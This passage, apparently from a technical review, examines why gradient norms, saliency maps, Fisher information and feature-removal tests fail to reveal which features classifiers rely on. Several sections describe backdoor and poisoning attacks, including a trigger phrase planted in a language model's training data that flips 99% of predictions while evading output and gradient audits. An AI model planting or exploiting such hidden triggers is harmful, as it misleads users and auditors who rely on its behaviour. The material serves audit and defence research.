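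1. Take a two-class model with logit s(x), and add an input v that is zero in every test example.
2. Give a second model the logit s(x) + Wv. Since v is zero throughout the test data, both models have the same outputs there.
3. The second model's gradient has an extra entry, W. Increasing W turns the gradient as close to perpendicular to the first model's as one likes.
4. In later use, let v be 1 for some inputs. Their logits rise by W, so predictions of the other class flip.

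They tried this with a logistic model, setting W to 8. On the test data, both models had 82.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.020. When v became active, the second model's accuracy fell to 40.9%. The cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 when gradients point in the same direction, was only 0.19.

The gradient norm alone would have revealed the difference between this pair. A similarity of 0.19 implies that the norm of the logit gradient rose from about 1.5 to 8.1. The logit scale can't explain this increase, because the outputs were identical.

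The theorem shows that such pairs exist but does not show that they are common. An exactly constant input is a special case, but a second theorem covers inputs that vary slightly in the test data. The less the input varies, the closer the two models' outputs become, while their gradients stay far apart.

Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that nobody can certify a model against this kind of failure before deployment without access to its internals, for example when a company offers the model only through an online service. That holds if the auditor sees outputs only for the test data. An auditor who can choose the inputs could set v to 1 in a single test example and watch the output change, but it is hard to know which input to try.

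### Equal norms from the animal or the background

The gradient norm can also fail to distinguish two networks that rely on different features. Suppose three linear classifiers tell cats from foxes using two inputs. The first, x₁, measures how catlike the animal looks, and the second, x₂, measures how much the background looks like a room. Every test cat is indoors, at (1, 1), and every test fox is outdoors, at (−1, −1). The classifiers differ only in the weights they use to compute the cat logit minus the fox logit.

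| Measure | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on animal and background | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Probability margin on test images | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Entropy on test images (nats) | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Norm of the logit-margin gradient | 3 | 3 | 2.1 |
| First-order distance to the boundary | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Probability of "cat" for a cat outdoors, at (1, −1) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

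Classifiers A and B match on prediction margin, predictive entropy and input-gradient norm across the test images, but B confidently labels an outdoor cat a fox. The norm does not record which pixel each gradient entry belongs to, so it cannot show which parts of an image a classifier relies on.

C has the smallest norm and the largest distance to the boundary, although half of its evidence comes from the background. Its weights, (1.5, 1.5), have the smallest norm of any that give these test outputs, so a training penalty on the squared gradient norm would favour C over A and increase reliance on the background.

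### Do large gradients mark the features that matter?

One could instead look at the individual gradient entries, for example as a heatmap over the pixels. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested whether pixels with large gradients are the informative ones in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* They ranked each image's pixels by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit. They made two versions of each dataset, one keeping only the highest-ranked pixels and the other only the lowest-ranked, and trained a new network on each.

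The high-gradient pixels were more informative for small networks trained on house numbers. On pictures of clothing, the gradient ranking was no better than a random one. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, when fewer than 40% of the pixels remained, networks trained on low-gradient pixels were more accurate than those trained on high-gradient pixels. For adversarially trained networks, the high-gradient pixels were more informative on all four datasets.

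This test shows which pixels contain information about the class, which may differ from the pixels the original network relied on. Shah and colleagues therefore also built images in which only one half determined the class. That half contained a handwritten 0 or 1, and the other half contained a fixed pattern. The digit appeared at random in the top or bottom half. Standard networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern almost never changed a prediction, yet their gradients were large in both halves. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients were large only in the top half.

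Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the gradient for one image also highlights places where other images have their digit. They proved a version of it for very wide networks with one hidden layer. If the informative block can be in any of several positions, some maximum-margin classifier has a gradient that is equally large at all of those positions and zero elsewhere.

Leakage makes sense because a gradient measures how changing the image would affect the output, not what produced the current output. A network that has to find a digit in either half must respond to changes in both, even though its prediction for a particular image depends on only one.

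Adversarial training also produces sparser gradient maps, with most of the gradient in fewer pixels. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. If every pixel can change by at most ε, a linear function can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Training against such changes therefore acts like a penalty on that sum, which favours gradients with few non-zero entries. They prove this for two-layer ReLU networks in the limit of unlimited data and width and ever smaller pixel changes, using a training objective that exactly matches adversarial training only for some losses.

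A sparse map can still highlight the wrong feature. Suppose the background signal in the cat and fox images were slightly stronger, with x₂ equal to 1.2 for cats and −1.2 for foxes. A logit margin of 3 would then require a weight of 3 on the animal alone or 2.5 on the background alone, so a penalty on the sum of absolute weights would put all the weight on the background.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training made the maps sparser and steadier under added noise on three image datasets. But the maps changed more relative to the change in the logits. On CIFAR-10, this ratio rose from 2.33 to 2.55, and accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5%. Part of the rise may come from smaller changes in the logits, which adversarial training is meant to produce. Smoothing the network's internal features during training reduced the ratio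 on all three datasets, though only to 2.54 on CIFAR-10.

### Splitting the gradient norm by group

Summing the squared gradient entries separately for each group of inputs, then averaging over examples, keeps some information about the gradient's direction. Network A gets 9 for the animal and 0 for the background, and network B gets the reverse. The group totals add up to the usual squared norm and come from the same gradient, so they take no extra passes through the network. The main work is defining the groups. A table already has named fields, but separating an object from its background requires an outline of the object in every photograph.

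Fields in different units need a common scale, so people often multiply each gradient entry by the standard deviation of its input. The scaled entry for the unused input in the theorem is then zero, however large its gradient, because that input's standard deviation on the test data is zero. Reporting both the scaled and unscaled totals is safer.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested grouped gradients on 720 small language models, each trained to follow a hidden decision rule. Every input had ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and the rule depended on one to four of them. Another language model received ten of the trained model's decisions, tried to work out the rule and predicted further decisions. In some tests it also received a gradient score for each field, the sum of the gradient norms of that field's tokens.

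For models not trained to explain their decisions, the gradient scores raised prediction accuracy from 75.0% to 77.9%. They helped more with finding the relevant fields, raising the F1 score, which balances missed fields against wrongly named ones, from 61.6% to 73.6%. The scores separated relevant from irrelevant fields with an AUROC above 0.79. Several more complex tools for examining a model's internals gave no reliable improvement. When models had learned to explain their rules truthfully, asking them gave an accuracy of 81.8%, compared with 75.8% for plain gradients.

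These results are compatible with those of Shah and colleagues, because each rule tested the same fields for every input, as in their experiment where the digit was always at the top. Grouped gradients are therefore more trustworthy for named fields than for photographs in which the object's position varies. The rules were also artificial, and the models had only about two billion parameters.

Reducing the gradients to a single number loses much of this benefit. Shakhovska and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict which Telegram messages people would forward widely. They simulated an attacker who adds a rare cue to some of the widely forwarded training messages, and later to other messages to change their predicted class. Drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the classifier's weights and a reference.

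| Share of widely forwarded training messages with the cue | Accuracy on validation messages with the same cue | Attack success | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 28% | 0.098 |
| 15% | 75% | 66% | 0.105 |
| 35% | 79% | 77% | 0.120 |
| 60% | 82% | 84% | 0.150 |
| 80% | 89% | 88% | 0.177 |

Accuracy was misleading because it improved as the attack grew stronger. Shakhovska and colleagues stress that drift rose with attack success, but it stayed below 0.20, their limit for an acceptable model. In another of their experiments on the same messages, a classifier trained on 2,400 messages without any attack had a drift of 0.18. The individual weights were more informative, since half of the 20 largest weight increases were for parts of the cue.

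### Finding the most sensitive directions

The input Fisher information matrix F gives the sensitive directions directly, without groups chosen in advance. Its trace served earlier as a label-free gradient norm. To form F, the input gradient of each class's log-probability is multiplied by itself as an outer product, and the resulting matrices are summed, weighted by the class probabilities. A small change δ to the input changes the predicted distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about ½δᵀFδ.

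For the two-pixel cat photograph, F has 0.74 and 3.56 on its diagonal and 0.72 off it. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues measure how sensitive the prediction is along each. The first direction is (0.23, 0.97), with an eigenvalue of 3.74, and the second is (0.97, −0.23), with an eigenvalue of 0.57. A small step along the first direction changes the prediction about 6.6 times as much as an equal step along the second. The second pixel matters more because it separates cat from dog, while the first pixel raises both logits equally.

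Sengupta and Anastasio avoid building the full matrix, which would have over 22 billion entries for a photograph with 150,528 coordinates. With C classes, at most C − 1 of its eigenvalues are non-zero, and one can find them from a C-by-C matrix of dot products between the class gradients. As with the trace, the main computation is one backward pass per class.

One study compared two network designs, VGG16 and ResNet18, at detecting enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. Their precision was similar, at 0.77 and 0.80, but in the example images the pixels VGG16 was most sensitive to lay near the edges of the heart, while ResNet18's were more spread out. Accuracy could not have revealed this difference. According to the study, the difference describes local behaviour and does not show that either network uses more medically appropriate evidence.

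With two classes, only one eigenvalue is non-zero, and its eigenvector points along the gradient of the logit margin. The X-ray maps are therefore rescaled versions of an ordinary gradient map, which takes one backward pass. In tests that replaced up to 3% of the pixels with noise, the method identified influential pixels better than six other heatmap methods, but the comparison did not include plain gradients. On the X-rays and retinal scans, a small adversarial change to the image also changed the maps almost completely, so a map for one image may not apply even to a very similar one.

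### Removing evidence and watching the margin

Cenacchi and colleagues' tests on tabular data require no gradients. They remove a field by replacing it with a typical value from the training data, first each field alone and then several together, in the order described earlier. The flip budget is the number of removals needed to change the predicted class. The collapse area is the average share of the margin lost as fields are removed, counting the unaltered input as zero loss.

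For an indoor cat, replacing an input with 0 gives:

| Margin after removing | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The animal | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| The background | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collapse area | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The individual removals show what each network relies on, which the collapse area cannot show because it is the same for A and B. The collapse area measures how few groups support a prediction, so A scores as more fragile than C even though A relies only on the animal. The list of margins is therefore worth keeping alongside the summary score.

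Cenacchi and colleagues combined the flip budget, the collapse area and the effect of partly degrading the fields into one score. It identified brittle confident predictions with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.434 for each of top-class probability, entropy and margin. Those three have the same AUROC because six of the seven datasets have only two classes. On data with fields that were actually missing or unavailable, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.472 for top-class probability.

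The computation grows with the number of groups. With 20 fields and a path of five removals, it takes 25 forward passes per input, and partial degradation adds more. The result also depends on the grouping and on the replacement values, which can create inputs unlike any real ones. If a network's logit margin for the indoor cat were 3 times the larger of x₁ and x₂, removing either input alone would not change the margin, even though the prediction depends on having at least one of them. Removing pairs of groups would reveal this, but 20 fields have 190 pairs.

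Removal also does not detect the unused input in the theorem, because that input is always zero and replacing it with its typical value leaves it at zero. The gradient detects it in a linear model but can miss it in a ReLU network, where the slope can be zero at v = 0 and steep farther away, as in the earlier one-input example.

Shakhovska and colleagues met this problem in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They planted a trigger phrase in 20% of one class's training messages. Adding the phrase to messages of the other class then changed the model's prediction to the first class for 99% of them, compared with 39% when the phrase had not been planted in training. Neither the model's outputs nor a gradient-based audit on ordinary messages revealed the trigger. The experiment used one training run per setting, but the audit was very unlikely to succeed because the messages it examined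 never contained the phrase. Finding such a trigger requires switching on candidate inputs and checking the output, which is easy for a table with 12 columns but impractical for every possible phrase.
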